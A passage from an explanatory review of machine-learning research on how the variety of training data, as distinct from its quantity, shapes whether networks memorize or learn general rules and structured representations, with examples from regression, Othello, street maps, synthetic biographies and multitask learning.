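Suppose, in one dimension, that the only stored tasks are the slopes 1 and −1, and the prompt comes from a new task with slope 0.5. The first pair is x = 1, y = 0.5, which happens to have no noise. Slope 1 has an error of 0.5, so its weight is exp(−0.25/0.5) = 0.607. Slope −1 has an error of 1.5, so its weight is exp(−2.25/0.5) = 0.011. The memorizing predictor therefore estimates the slope as (0.607 − 0.011)/(0.607 + 0.011) = 0.96, while ridge regression estimates it as 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

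| Pairs in the prompt | True slope | Memorizing estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, x = 1, y = 0.5 | 0.5 (new task) | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Four such pairs | 0.5 (new task) | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| One pair, x = 1, y = 1 | 1 (stored task) | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On a task that isn't stored, the memorizing predictor puts more weight on the wrong slope as evidence accumulates, while ridge regression approaches the right one. The memorizing predictor is better on stored tasks, so it is puzzling that a network would ever stop using it.

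Raventós and colleagues found that with up to about 64 tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorizing predictor's error and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it became more like ridge regression, and somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks it began to do about as well as ridge regression on new tasks. As it did so, its performance on the training tasks got worse.

They found this threshold by increasing the amount of training at each number of tasks. Training on more sequences per task eventually made the model's predictions more like the memorizing predictor's when the number of tasks was below the threshold, and more like ridge regression when it was above. If this is right, adding data without adding variety can push a model in either direction, depending on how varied the data already is.

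A lack of room to store the tasks probably doesn't fully explain why the network stops memorising. At the threshold, storing the tasks would take between 131,072 and 262,144 numbers, and a standard transformer of this size has roughly 1.6 million parameters. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the model was storing the tasks imprecisely. They blurred each task in the memorising predictor into a small cloud, choosing the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better than this predictor.

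Weight decay lowered the threshold, as expected if memorising more examples requires larger weights. But Varma and colleagues found that its strength made no difference in modular addition. The results probably differ because both solutions to modular addition fit the training set perfectly, so only the relative size of their weights matters. In the regression task, memorising fits the training set better, so a stronger penalty on large weights can shift the model to the simpler method.

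### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned that balance into a formula. They treat a model's predictions as a mixture of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, with the weights depending on how well each fits the training data and how complicated it is. After N training steps on M tasks, the log of the odds in favour of memorizing is

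η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL(M) − ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average error is on the training tasks. K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the two predictors. The researchers estimated each one by compressing the predictor's code and data and taking the size of the smallest file. The memorizing predictor has to include its list of tasks, so its file grows with M. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour.

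Early in training N is small and the complexity term dominates, so the simpler method has the advantage. As training continues, fit matters more, and memorizing can eventually take over because it fits better. More tasks delay this by making the list longer and by bringing the two predictors' errors closer together. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term and halving ΔL would make memorizing take over 16 times later.

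With only these three constants, the formula predicted transformers' outputs very well throughout training. It explained 97 per cent of the variance on average in linear regression, and did about as well on two other tasks, one of which involved guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. This strongly supports a trade-off between fit and complexity. The evidence is weaker for using file size to measure how hard a solution is for a transformer to implement, which Wurgaft and colleagues call a crucial limitation.

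They also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold. In the urn experiments, models trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorizing during training. The threshold would then be the number of tasks beyond which memorizing takes longer than the training run, rather than a point beyond which models never memorize. Raventós and colleagues had quadrupled the training time for a smaller model and seen no drift back, but they could have missed a slow enough drift. The number of tasks it takes to stop memorizing may therefore depend on how long the model is trained.

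Kotha (2024), in *Lower Diversity Accelerates Convergence for Regression*, found that transformers trained on an intermediate number of tasks learned ridge regression much faster than those trained on an unlimited supply, but later switched to memorizing. With 32 tasks they never learned ridge regression, and with 4,096 they were no faster than with an unlimited supply. In this setting, variety helped models retain the general method more than it helped them learn it. Kotha had no explanation for the faster learning.

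The effect of model size isn't settled. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more, and Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging their smaller model raised the number of tasks it needed to stop memorizing. But *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that larger models generalized from fewer examples in modular addition. Nobody can safely extrapolate these thresholds to a language model thousands of times larger.

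### Tasks that overlap

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), Kwon, Xu and colleagues use "diversity" in a different sense, comparing training on one broad family of regression tasks with training on two narrower families that together cover the same range. The hidden vectors w of each narrower family lie in their own flat subspace (a plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions), and the two subspaces share some directions.

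They analysed a simplified transformer with a single layer of linear attention, which starts with very small weights and at first learns extremely slowly. The shared directions occur in both families, so they provide twice as strong a training signal as the others. The model learns them first, and this strengthens a weight that all the directions use, after which the rest follow quickly. If κ is the fraction of each family's directions that the other shares, the time for the slow early phase, relative to training on the single broad family, is approximately

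(1 + κ) / (1 + √κ).

This equals 1 when the families share no directions or all of them, and 0.88 when they share half. The minimum is 0.83, at an overlap of about 17 per cent, so diversity of this kind shortens the early phase by at most about 17 per cent. The derivation assumes a relation between the two learning speeds, though simulations agree with it closely.

This is consistent with Kotha's result, because Kotha varied the number of tasks within one family. Variety might also help because tasks with a common part give a network more practice on that part. Kwon and colleagues also show that the trained model can handle new tasks anywhere in the combined space of the two families, including mixtures that never occurred in training, but not tasks outside that space.

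### A rule doesn't always have a shape

The regression experiments are good evidence that variety can make a network learn a general method, but they are little evidence about geometry. Raventós and colleagues compared only predictions, and Wurgaft and colleagues emphasised that their analysis did not need the model's weights. Kwon and colleagues' model has flat subspaces because of how they constructed the tasks.

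Models can also generalize late without any striking change in the shape of their representations. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022, *Omnigrok*) produced grokking on images, language and molecules. They attribute it to a mismatch between how training error and test error depend on the size of the weights, and they think representation learning is why grokking is so dramatic in arithmetic.

In modular addition, the circular shape comes from the rule itself, because equal sums force equal steps. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that circles being able to solve the problem doesn't explain why training finds them. One possible explanation is a preference for small weights. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) simulates a network that has already memorized its training sums and then only shrinks its weights while keeping its training error at zero. The simulation produces both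 the delayed generalization and the circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) adds that several frequencies compete within each neuron, the starting weights determine which one dominates, and weight decay then removes the rest.

Facts about the world seldom follow from such a rule. No equation gives the position of Lyon from the positions of other cities, so a network has to store something for each city. The argument about storage can still apply to the relations between cities. A thousand cities have 499,500 distances between pairs, and a network could compute all of them from 2,000 coordinates. Using coordinates would save little storage if the training text mentioned only a few distances, but it would take far less than storing each distance separately if the text mentioned most of them.

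This explains why a network might store coordinates, but not why its vectors would form a recognizable map. The network could store the same 2,000 numbers in a scrambled form and unscramble them in a later layer. Whether that takes more resources depends on how hard the unscrambling is, and we can't work that out by counting the cities and distances.

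## 2022 to 2026: Board games, street maps and reworded facts

Researchers have also trained networks on game records, driving directions and invented biographies to study what happens when the same world or fact appears in many situations. They know exactly which game, street map or facts the data describe, so they can check how much the network has learned about them.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

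In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can alter squares far from where the disc lands.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in Othello from the earlier moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the network received no information about the board itself. One copy was trained on tournament games and another on games of random legal moves. The researchers then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal vectors. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers.

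| | Untrained | Tournament games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | none | about 112,000 | 20 million |
| Illegal moves | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares misread by a linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Squares misread by a two-layer probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Memorizing games can't explain the low rate of illegal moves. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the random training set, but the network still made illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

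*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probe did poorly because it was trained to predict the wrong attribute. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than the disc's colour. Let m be +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour is then m × t, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with at most 75.0 per cent for a linear probe for colour.

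The network also uses these directions. The researchers added a vector that turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The vector reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The researchers studied only the network trained on random games, so their result doesn't show whether using the right attribute would also improve the results for the tournament network.

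Random play reaches many positions that strong players would avoid, so the random games cover more of the possible situations. But there were also about 180 times as many of them. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on samples of different sizes from the same two collections. These are the shares of illegal moves for GPT-2, starting from random weights:

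| Training games | Tournament | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| About 113,000 | 5.6% | |
| 200,000 | | 13.6% |
| 2 million | | 10.4% |
| About 23.8 million | | below 0.1% |

With 20,000 games, all seven models did better after training on tournament play, and GPT-2 made fewer illegal moves after 113,000 tournament games than after 2 million random ones. The results for the two kinds of training aren't strictly comparable, because each model was tested on the kind of games it had trained on, and expert play is presumably easier to predict. At these sizes, Yuan and Søgaard also measured the models' moves, not how well a probe could read the board. Still, random games may have had the advantage in the original comparison largely because there were more of them.

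The random column doesn't isolate the effect of quantity either, since every extra game brings new positions. The Othello results therefore support only the weak conclusion that the board was easier to read from a network trained on far more games, covering far more positions.

They also provide little evidence about shape, because a probe that reads each square separately would work just as well if the network's vectors for neighbouring squares had nothing in common. In the example positions that Yuan and Søgaard show for their two best models, a square's vector is most similar to that of an adjacent square. This hints at a board-like layout, but they didn't test whether it depends on the variety of the games.

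### Taxi routes and random walks

A test of whether a model makes legal moves can be very easy to pass. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

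Their own tests evaluate models several steps ahead. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The first of three training sets contained the shortest routes for taxi journeys. The second also contained shortest routes, but computed after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks.

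A model with a coherent map should treat two routes alike if they reach the same intersection with the same destination still ahead. To test this, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. They counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every step a probability above 1 per cent. The pair of routes failed the test if the model rejected even one continuation. They called the average score "compression".

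The model should also distinguish between routes that end in different situations. For pairs of such routes, the researchers looked for the shortest continuations possible after one route but not the other. "Distinction recall" is the share of these continuations that the model also accepted after only the correct route. "Distinction precision" is the share of the distinctions the model made that were real.

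| | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequences | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Legal next turns | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intersection read by a linear probe | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid journeys with 10% random detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

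The last row gives the results when the researchers replaced one turn in ten, on average, with a random legal one. Without these detours, all three models produced valid journeys at least 96 per cent of the time. With them, the models trained on shortest routes almost always failed. Their training data contained no examples of drivers recovering from a wrong turn, whereas random walks took drivers to many places off the direct route.

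Variety and quantity increase together here too, and the model analysed for the plain shortest routes was smaller than the other two (89 million parameters against 1.5 billion). But the altered shortest routes, in the middle column, are a useful but imperfect control. They provided more than ten times as many sequences as the plain ones, for a model about 17 times larger, and the scores hardly changed. Random walks provided only three times as many sequences as the altered routes, for a model of the same size, and the scores rose sharply. Quantity alone does not easily explain this pattern, so the street maps are better evidence for variety than the Othello comparison.

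Even the random-walk model didn't have a coherent map. It passed the compression test every time when the researchers checked only the next turn, but failed half the time when they checked longer continuations. They also drew the map implied by 6,400 of its journeys, adding a new street only when a journey required one. This map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over others. When the researchers put random errors into correct journeys at the same rate as the model's errors, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the model's results.

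Vafa and colleagues also applied these tests to the two Othello networks from 2022. The networks had looked much more alike on the ordinary measures, but the tournament network scored 0.00 for compression and the random-game network scored 0.98. When the researchers replaced about one move in ten with another legal move, 5 per cent of the tournament network's games remained valid, compared with 97 per cent of the random-game network's.

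The tests measure how consistently a model behaves, while the probe measures whether the current location can be read from the model's internal representations. The probe recovered the shortest-route model's location 91 per cent of the time, although the model's behaviour was incoherent. Neither the tests nor the probe measures whether nearby intersections have nearby vectors, which later experiments with city coordinates examined.

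### Separating a fact from its wording

A fact in a text comes with incidental detail, such as the words around it and the sentences before it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied how this detail affects what a network stores. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and wrote a six-sentence biography for each. They trained a small GPT-2 model on the biographies, then trained it to answer questions about half the people and tested it on the other half. The model had read the second group's biographies but had never seen questions about them.

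They kept the model and training settings the same and changed only the biographies:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings in the standard order | 41% |
| Five shuffled versions of the same sentences | 70% |
| Five versions, both reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

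The model in the first row had memorized its training text almost perfectly. It could continue a biography correctly but couldn't answer questions about the person in it. A model more than five times larger still failed after 1,350 passes through the single biographies.

Probing the model's last layer showed why. Just before each of the six facts in a biography, the researchers tried to read all the person's attributes from that layer, using nearly linear probes that made a small adjustment to the input vectors. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, in the standard order, they could identify the employer only about 2 per cent of the time until immediately before its name, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. When it had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, they could identify the employer 99.9 per cent of the time before the text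 had stated any of the six facts.

Changing the context in which a fact appears can lead a network to learn the fact separately from its wording. If a person's employer always comes fifth, the network can predict it from the person's name, but also from the combination of birth date, city, university and subject in the preceding sentences. That combination is no help when a question supplies only the name. Shuffling the sentences makes the combination unreliable, because the employer sometimes comes first. The link between the name and the employer stays the same in every version, so only a rule based on the name always works.

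Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version of this argument by shuffling the sentences in pairs. The pairs could appear in any order, but the birth date always came before the birth city. The model then predicted the city much better once it had seen the date, because it still relied on the one connection that the shuffling left intact.

The second row of the table shows that each fact has to appear in varied arrangements. Shuffling one biography per person makes the whole collection more varied, but each person still appears in only one arrangement. This did slightly worse than the standard order, in which the birth date at least always came straight after the name.

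Varying one part of the data can still improve what a model learns from another. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and left the original group's single biographies unchanged. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, and probes showed that the model now tied more of those people's attributes to their names. It seems to have learned a general way of storing biographical facts. The extra text had to be similar in form to the original biographies. Adding a collection of Wikipedia articles and books didn't have this effect.

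Mixing questions into the original training is another remedy. When the researchers did this with questions about half the people, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. The questions present the facts in another context, one where only the name is given.

More recent work supports the basic result in other settings. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that varied examples let a model use a fact more flexibly than repetitions of one statement do. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that replacing repeated documents with complementary explanations of the same knowledge improved recall and understanding, even with the number of training tokens held fixed. It also changed which layers encoded the knowledge and how compactly. Simple paraphrasing helped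 less when the model processed more text in each training step.

The biography results all concern what information can be read from the model. Probes show when a person's employer becomes readable, but not whether similar employers have similar vectors. Most of the data had no interesting shape to find anyway, because the researchers assigned nearly all the attributes at random.

### Ten templates and a hundred facts

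*Facts in Stats*, by Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), reduces the problem to one small enough to analyze. It uses 100 facts and 10 templates. Each fact is a pair of tokens, a source and a target, like a country and its capital. Each template produces a sequence of 50 tokens, with a place for the source in the first half and one for the target in the second. The rest is filler made from three symbols, which follows a Markov chain, so each symbol depends only on the one before it.

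The variety level, from 0.1 to 0.9, is the share of templates in which each fact appears during training. At 0.1, each fact appears in one template, so the network sees 100 of the 1,000 possible fact-template pairings. At 0.9, it sees 900. Every fact and every template appears about equally often at all levels, and training always lasts 30,000 steps, so this experiment separates the effect of variety from that of quantity.

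Behnia and colleagues trained four-layer transformers and gave them the first half of a sequence to complete. A perfect completion had the right target in the right place, surrounded by filler that followed the template's pattern. They tested the models on pairings of facts and templates from the training data and on new pairings of familiar facts and templates.

The networks eventually mastered the training pairings at every level of variety, but how they did on unseen pairings depended on what differed between the templates:

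- **Only the positions differed.** Networks trained at levels of 0.1 or 0.2 made severe errors in recalling facts, and more training didn't fix them.
- **Only the filler differed.** Low variety merely delayed the recall of facts, probably because their fixed positions gave the network a strong cue. But below a level of 0.3, prolonged training made the filler in unseen pairings worse.
- **Both differed.** Recall of facts failed at low variety, and so did the filler.

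Using one layer or ten instead of four didn't prevent the failures of recall at the lowest levels.

Variety also slowed early learning. The more templates a fact appeared in, the longer the network took to recall it, even in pairings from the training data. After about 3,000 steps, intermediate levels of variety gave the best results on unseen pairings. By about 16,000 steps, the high-variety networks had caught up, while most low-variety ones remained stuck. A researcher who stopped early could therefore conclude that variety was harmful. Similarly, Kotha's regression models learned the general method sooner with less varied training but failed to keep it.

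### Replacing parts of the network

To find out what went wrong at low variety, Behnia and colleagues first took a network trained at a level of 0.1 and retrained only its output layer on data with a level of 0.9. The output layer converts the final vectors into scores for each token. Retraining it hardly helped, so the vectors reaching that layer must already have been poor. When they instead froze the rest of a network after high-variety training, an output layer trained on low-variety data worked perfectly.

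They then trained new networks at a level of 0.1 with some parts taken from a successful high-variety network. These parts were the input vectors for the tokens, the attention patterns (which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones) and the output layer. The table shows results on unseen pairings after 10,000 steps, for templates that differed in both positions and filler.

| Parts taken from the high-variety network | Correct facts | Correct positions |
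|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 54% |
| Output layer | 60% | 59% |
| Attention patterns | 32% | 97% |
| Input vectors | 5% | 99% |
| Attention patterns and output layer | 83% | 99% |
| Input vectors and output layer | 89% | 99% |
| All three | 96% | 100% |

With only good input vectors or attention patterns, the network learned where facts belong but often inserted the wrong one. It also needed a good output layer to recall facts well. The output layer also caused the slow start at high variety. When the researchers supplied a good output layer and froze it, networks learned the facts at about the same pace at every variety level from 0.5 to 0.9.

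The transplanted parts came from a network that had trained on at least 800 of the 900 pairings that counted as unseen here. The experiment therefore shows that a network can fit low-variety data and still handle new pairings, but not that low-variety data could have produced those parts.

### Why good solutions can exist and still not appear

The researchers' main inference follows from dividing the prediction penalty into two parts. If θ again stands for the parameters, then

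L_total(θ) = L_seen(θ) + L_unseen(θ),

where the first part covers the pairings in the training data and the second covers the rest. Suppose some set of parameters θ* makes both parts as small as they can be. Then θ* is also a best possible solution for the seen pairings alone, however few there are. The success of the high-variety networks indicates that a network of this size can get at least very close to such parameters.

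So good parameters are within the network's capacity at every level of variety, and they fit even the narrow training data perfectly. When variety is low, other parameters fit the seen pairings equally well but fail on the rest, and training ends up at those. Variety changes which parameters training reaches and how quickly it reaches them.

Behnia and colleagues leave open how it does this. With more variety, the narrow solutions may stop fitting the training data, or they may still fit it while the general ones become easier to reach. Only the second possibility strictly concerns the path training takes. The storage required could contribute to either, since a network that stored every pairing separately would need 100 entries at the lowest level of variety and 900 at the highest.

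The good parameters may be hard to find, but that can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also took a one-layer network that had learned the general solution from varied data and kept training it on narrow data, at a level of 0.1. It started with perfect scores and then got worse on all three measures. Varma and colleagues saw much the same in modular addition when they cut the number of examples. If the general solution already fits the narrow data as well as possible, the prediction penalty can't be what moves the network away from it. Something else must favour the narrow solution, perhaps a preference for smaller weights or the randomness of training.

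### What happens to the vectors

Unlike the earlier studies of facts, *Facts in Stats* also measures an aspect of shape. For templates that differed only in the positions of the facts, the researchers collected the vectors at the source token and asked whether they grouped by fact or by template. They used the silhouette score,

s = (f − e) / max(f, e),

where e is a vector's average distance from the others with the same label and f is its average distance from the nearest group with a different label. The score is close to 1 for tight, separate groups and close to 0 when groups overlap. For example, if e is 1 and f is 4, the score is 0.75.

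As variety increased, the score for templates fell to around zero or below, while the score for facts barely changed. Vectors from unseen pairings fell into the same groups as vectors from seen pairings. The network was gradually removing the irrelevant context from its representation of each fact, as the argument about changing contexts predicts.

The high score for facts is less informative than the fading of the template, because the vectors came from the position of the source token, which itself identifies the fact. The score was high even at low levels of variety, where the network failed to recall facts in unseen pairings. The fading of the template makes the representation of each fact more consistent, but it doesn't arrange different facts into a circle, a line or a map. The 100 facts had no relations to one another that such a shape could reflect.

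*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) studies the relations between different concepts. One of its experiments uses SCAN, a small artificial language of commands such as "jump left twice", which a network must translate into sequences of actions. The researchers trained networks on between 4 and 80 per cent of the distinct commands, always with 100,000 training examples in total, so lower coverage meant more repetition of each command. For networks with 64-number vectors, accuracy on the test commands rose from 79.2 per cent at the lowest coverage to 99.9 per cent at the highest.

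Coverage also changed the angles between the vectors for individual words. At low coverage, the words clustered by role, with actions such as "jump" separate from modifiers such as "twice". At higher coverage, they spread out more evenly in all directions.

Lu and colleagues think that wider angles make words easier to combine, because similar vectors interfere with each other when a network has to use both. For the n vectors involved in a command, they calculate interference as

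maxᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

where the sum covers every vector aⱼ other than aᵢ. Two vectors at right angles score 0, and two at 60 degrees score 0.25. Within a given network, commands with higher scores were more likely to fail, though the relation was weak. At 4 per cent coverage, the correlation between interference and success was −0.22 for the 64-number networks. The researchers didn't compare raw scores between networks, because coverage and network size change their scale. The experiment is therefore good evidence that coverage alters the layout, but weaker evidence that this alteration is why the high-coverage networks did better.

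This change fits poorly with a simple version of the diversity hypothesis. Clusters of actions and modifiers represent the structure of the language more neatly than evenly spread vectors, but they appeared when the training data was least varied. The task rewards a network for keeping words distinct enough to combine freely, not for making the distances between words reflect their similarity.

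## 2021 to 2026: The argument that many tasks leave few possible representations

Memorising takes more resources as the data becomes more varied, which may explain why a network would switch to a general rule. Another argument for the effect of variety is that each task a network has to perform rules out some of the representations it could use, so after enough tasks only a few remain.

Surveyors do something similar when they find a position from distances, a method called trilateration. If a town is 5 km from a landmark at (0, 0), it could be anywhere on a circle around that landmark. If it is also 5 km from a landmark at (6, 0), it must be at (3, 4) or (3, −4). If it is 3 km from a third landmark at (0, 4), it must be at (3, 4). The third landmark helps only if it is off the line through the first two. A landmark at (3, 0), which is on that line, is 4 km from both candidates, so it can't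 distinguish them.

The distances determine where the town is, but they don't determine how a network will store its position. A network could store the coordinates themselves, which would give a flat map of all the towns. It could also store the three squared distances, 25, 25 and 9. A linear probe would still recover the coordinates perfectly, because

x = (d₁² − d₂² + 36) / 12 and y = (d₁² − d₃² + 16) / 8,

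where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the landmarks at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 4). But the vectors for all the towns would then lie on a curved bowl instead of a flat map. The constraints settle what information the network needs and leave the shape open.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, applied the argument to neural networks in general. They proposed that networks trained for different purposes, on different data and even on different media, are converging on one shared representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond here to images and text.

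One of their reasons is the multitask scaling hypothesis: fewer representations can serve N tasks than can serve some smaller number of tasks, so models trained on more tasks should have fewer solutions to choose from. If Sᵢ is the set of representations that work for task i, the ones that work for all N tasks are

S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_N.

Adding a task can shrink this set but never enlarge it. How much it shrinks depends on the task, and some tasks remove nothing, like the landmark at (3, 0). A small set can also contain very different members. Two distances left only two possible positions for the town, but they were 8 km apart.

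A large enough network can also solve each task separately. If one list of numbers works for distances and another works for compass directions, a longer list containing both works for both tasks. More tasks therefore don't force a large network to develop a shared representation unless something discourages separate solutions. Huh and colleagues accept that models can fit the same data with different internal representations. To explain convergence, they add the hypotheses that bigger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and that deep networks tend toward simple solutions, with a stronger tendency in bigger networks. The argument from constraints therefore relies on a tendency toward simplicity, as the argument from storage did.

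The hypothesis also doesn't separate variety from quantity, because Huh and colleagues count every training example, as well as every task, as a constraint. But an exact repeat adds no constraint, as with the repeated sums in the addition networks.

### The evidence for convergence

To compare two models, Huh and colleagues took each picture in a test set, found the pictures with the nearest vectors in each model, and calculated the share of these neighbours that the models had in common. They did this for 78 vision models, grouped by performance on a range of visual tasks. Models that did well on more tasks agreed more closely with one another.

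Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means that the models shared fewer than two of the ten neighbours per picture on average. The formula in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives unrelated models a score of about 0.01 on a test set of 1,024 pictures, so the agreement is weak but well above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the scores, which suggests that part of the gap comes from information missing from the captions.

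More capable models agree more in these comparisons, but this doesn't show that the number of training tasks is the reason, since they usually also differ from less capable models in size and training data. The closest evidence about changing the task comes from CLIP, a family of vision models trained on pictures together with their captions. CLIP models agreed with language models more than other vision models did, but agreed less after further training on ImageNet classification. The narrower task may have caused the fall, but so may the lack of captions in that training. A better test would keep the world fixed and vary the tasks, as *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) does with 5,075 cities.

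Huh and colleagues also worked out what the shared representation could be in an idealized world. They considered a network that learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. Its best possible representation f satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is how often the two occur together. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, the probabilities are the same for pictures and for text, so both kinds of network should arrange the events in the same way. As an example, they show that colours have roughly the same layout whether it comes from images or from language, and that it resembles the layout of human colour perception. This derivation depends on the statistics of the data and not on the number of tasks, and real captions don't correspond one-to-one to pictures.

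### How many questions it takes

Neuroscientists had already directly studied how the number of tasks affects representations, to learn why brains often represent different attributes along separate directions. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, gave each training example five hidden attributes. One network scrambled these into an input with a participation ratio of about 190. A second network then learned to answer yes-or-no questions about that input. Each question divided the five-dimensional attribute space in two with a random flat boundary.

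To check the layout, they fitted a linear function on one half of the attribute space and tested it on the other. As with the probe fitted on three of the four towns, this works when the layout is flat and regular but usually fails when it is tangled.

With one question, the network's vectors collapsed onto a line that recorded little except the answer, and with two they formed a roughly flat sheet. The table shows how many questions it took to score well at either classifying examples by a new boundary or predicting an attribute's value.

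| Kind of question | Over 90% correct on a new boundary | R² above 0.8 for an attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Random flat boundaries | 8 | 9 |
| Boundaries that divide the examples unevenly | 9 | 9 |
| Boundaries that apply in only part of the space | 14 | 14 |
| Only one question answered per example | 11 | 14 |

The questions only required the network to identify which side of a boundary an example was on, but it also learned to represent how large each attribute was. This is one of the clearer cases of a network learning a richer representation than any single task requires.

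The network could have kept the tangled layout, because a linear function of the tangled input could already answer such questions well. Johnston and Fusi attribute the change to how networks learn. In a simplified version, the network's answers are W·r(x), where r(x) is its internal vector for example x, and the correct answers are sign(Ax), where each row of A sets the direction of one boundary. However many questions there are, the correct answers vary mainly along five dimensions, because they all depend on the same five attributes. Training strengthens the part of r(x) that varies along those dimensions until it dominates the layout.

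Johnston and Fusi also tried questions with no such common structure. They cut the attribute space into a grid of cells and assigned each cell to "yes" or "no" at random. Networks trained only on these questions didn't develop the simple layout, and the results were worse with finer grids. Yet the grid questions were more varied in one sense, since knowing the answer to one helped very little in predicting the answer to another. Variety seems to produce a simple layout only when the tasks differ but depend on the same attributes in simple ways.

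A network trained on 15 flat boundaries kept a strongly regular layout even when it also had to answer more than 45 grid questions. This is encouraging for applying the argument to language, since most sentences have nothing to do with any particular attribute, such as latitude.

### Finding distances in probabilities

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) proved in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* that a network must represent the hidden attributes if it answers enough questions of this kind. Their network receives t noisy, scrambled observations of a point with D coordinates. For each boundary, it outputs the probability that the point is on a given side.

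The noise is essential. A point near a boundary could easily be on either side, so the right probability is close to 0.5, while for a point far away it is close to 0 or 1. Let μ be the best estimate of the point's position, c a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, b the boundary's offset from the origin, and σ the size of the noise. Then the right probability is

p = Φ((c·μ − b)√t / σ),

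where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. Working backwards from p gives c·μ − b, the distance from the boundary. This is trilateration with boundaries as the landmarks, and D boundaries in independent directions are enough to fix μ.

For example, suppose the boundaries are the two axes of a plane and σ/√t is 0.2. A probability of 0.84 that a point is to the right of the vertical axis places it 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.20 to the right. A probability of 0.31 that it is above the horizontal axis places it 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 below. Any network that outputs both probabilities correctly therefore has enough information to locate the point. Without noise, the correct probabilities would be 1 and 0, which would reveal only the quadrant.

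The theorem also implies that a linear function can recover μ from the network's internal vector, because the function that usually turns a network's output into a probability closely resembles Φ, so the two nearly cancel. When there are many more tasks than coordinates and the boundaries are chosen at random, the directions for different coordinates also become perpendicular.

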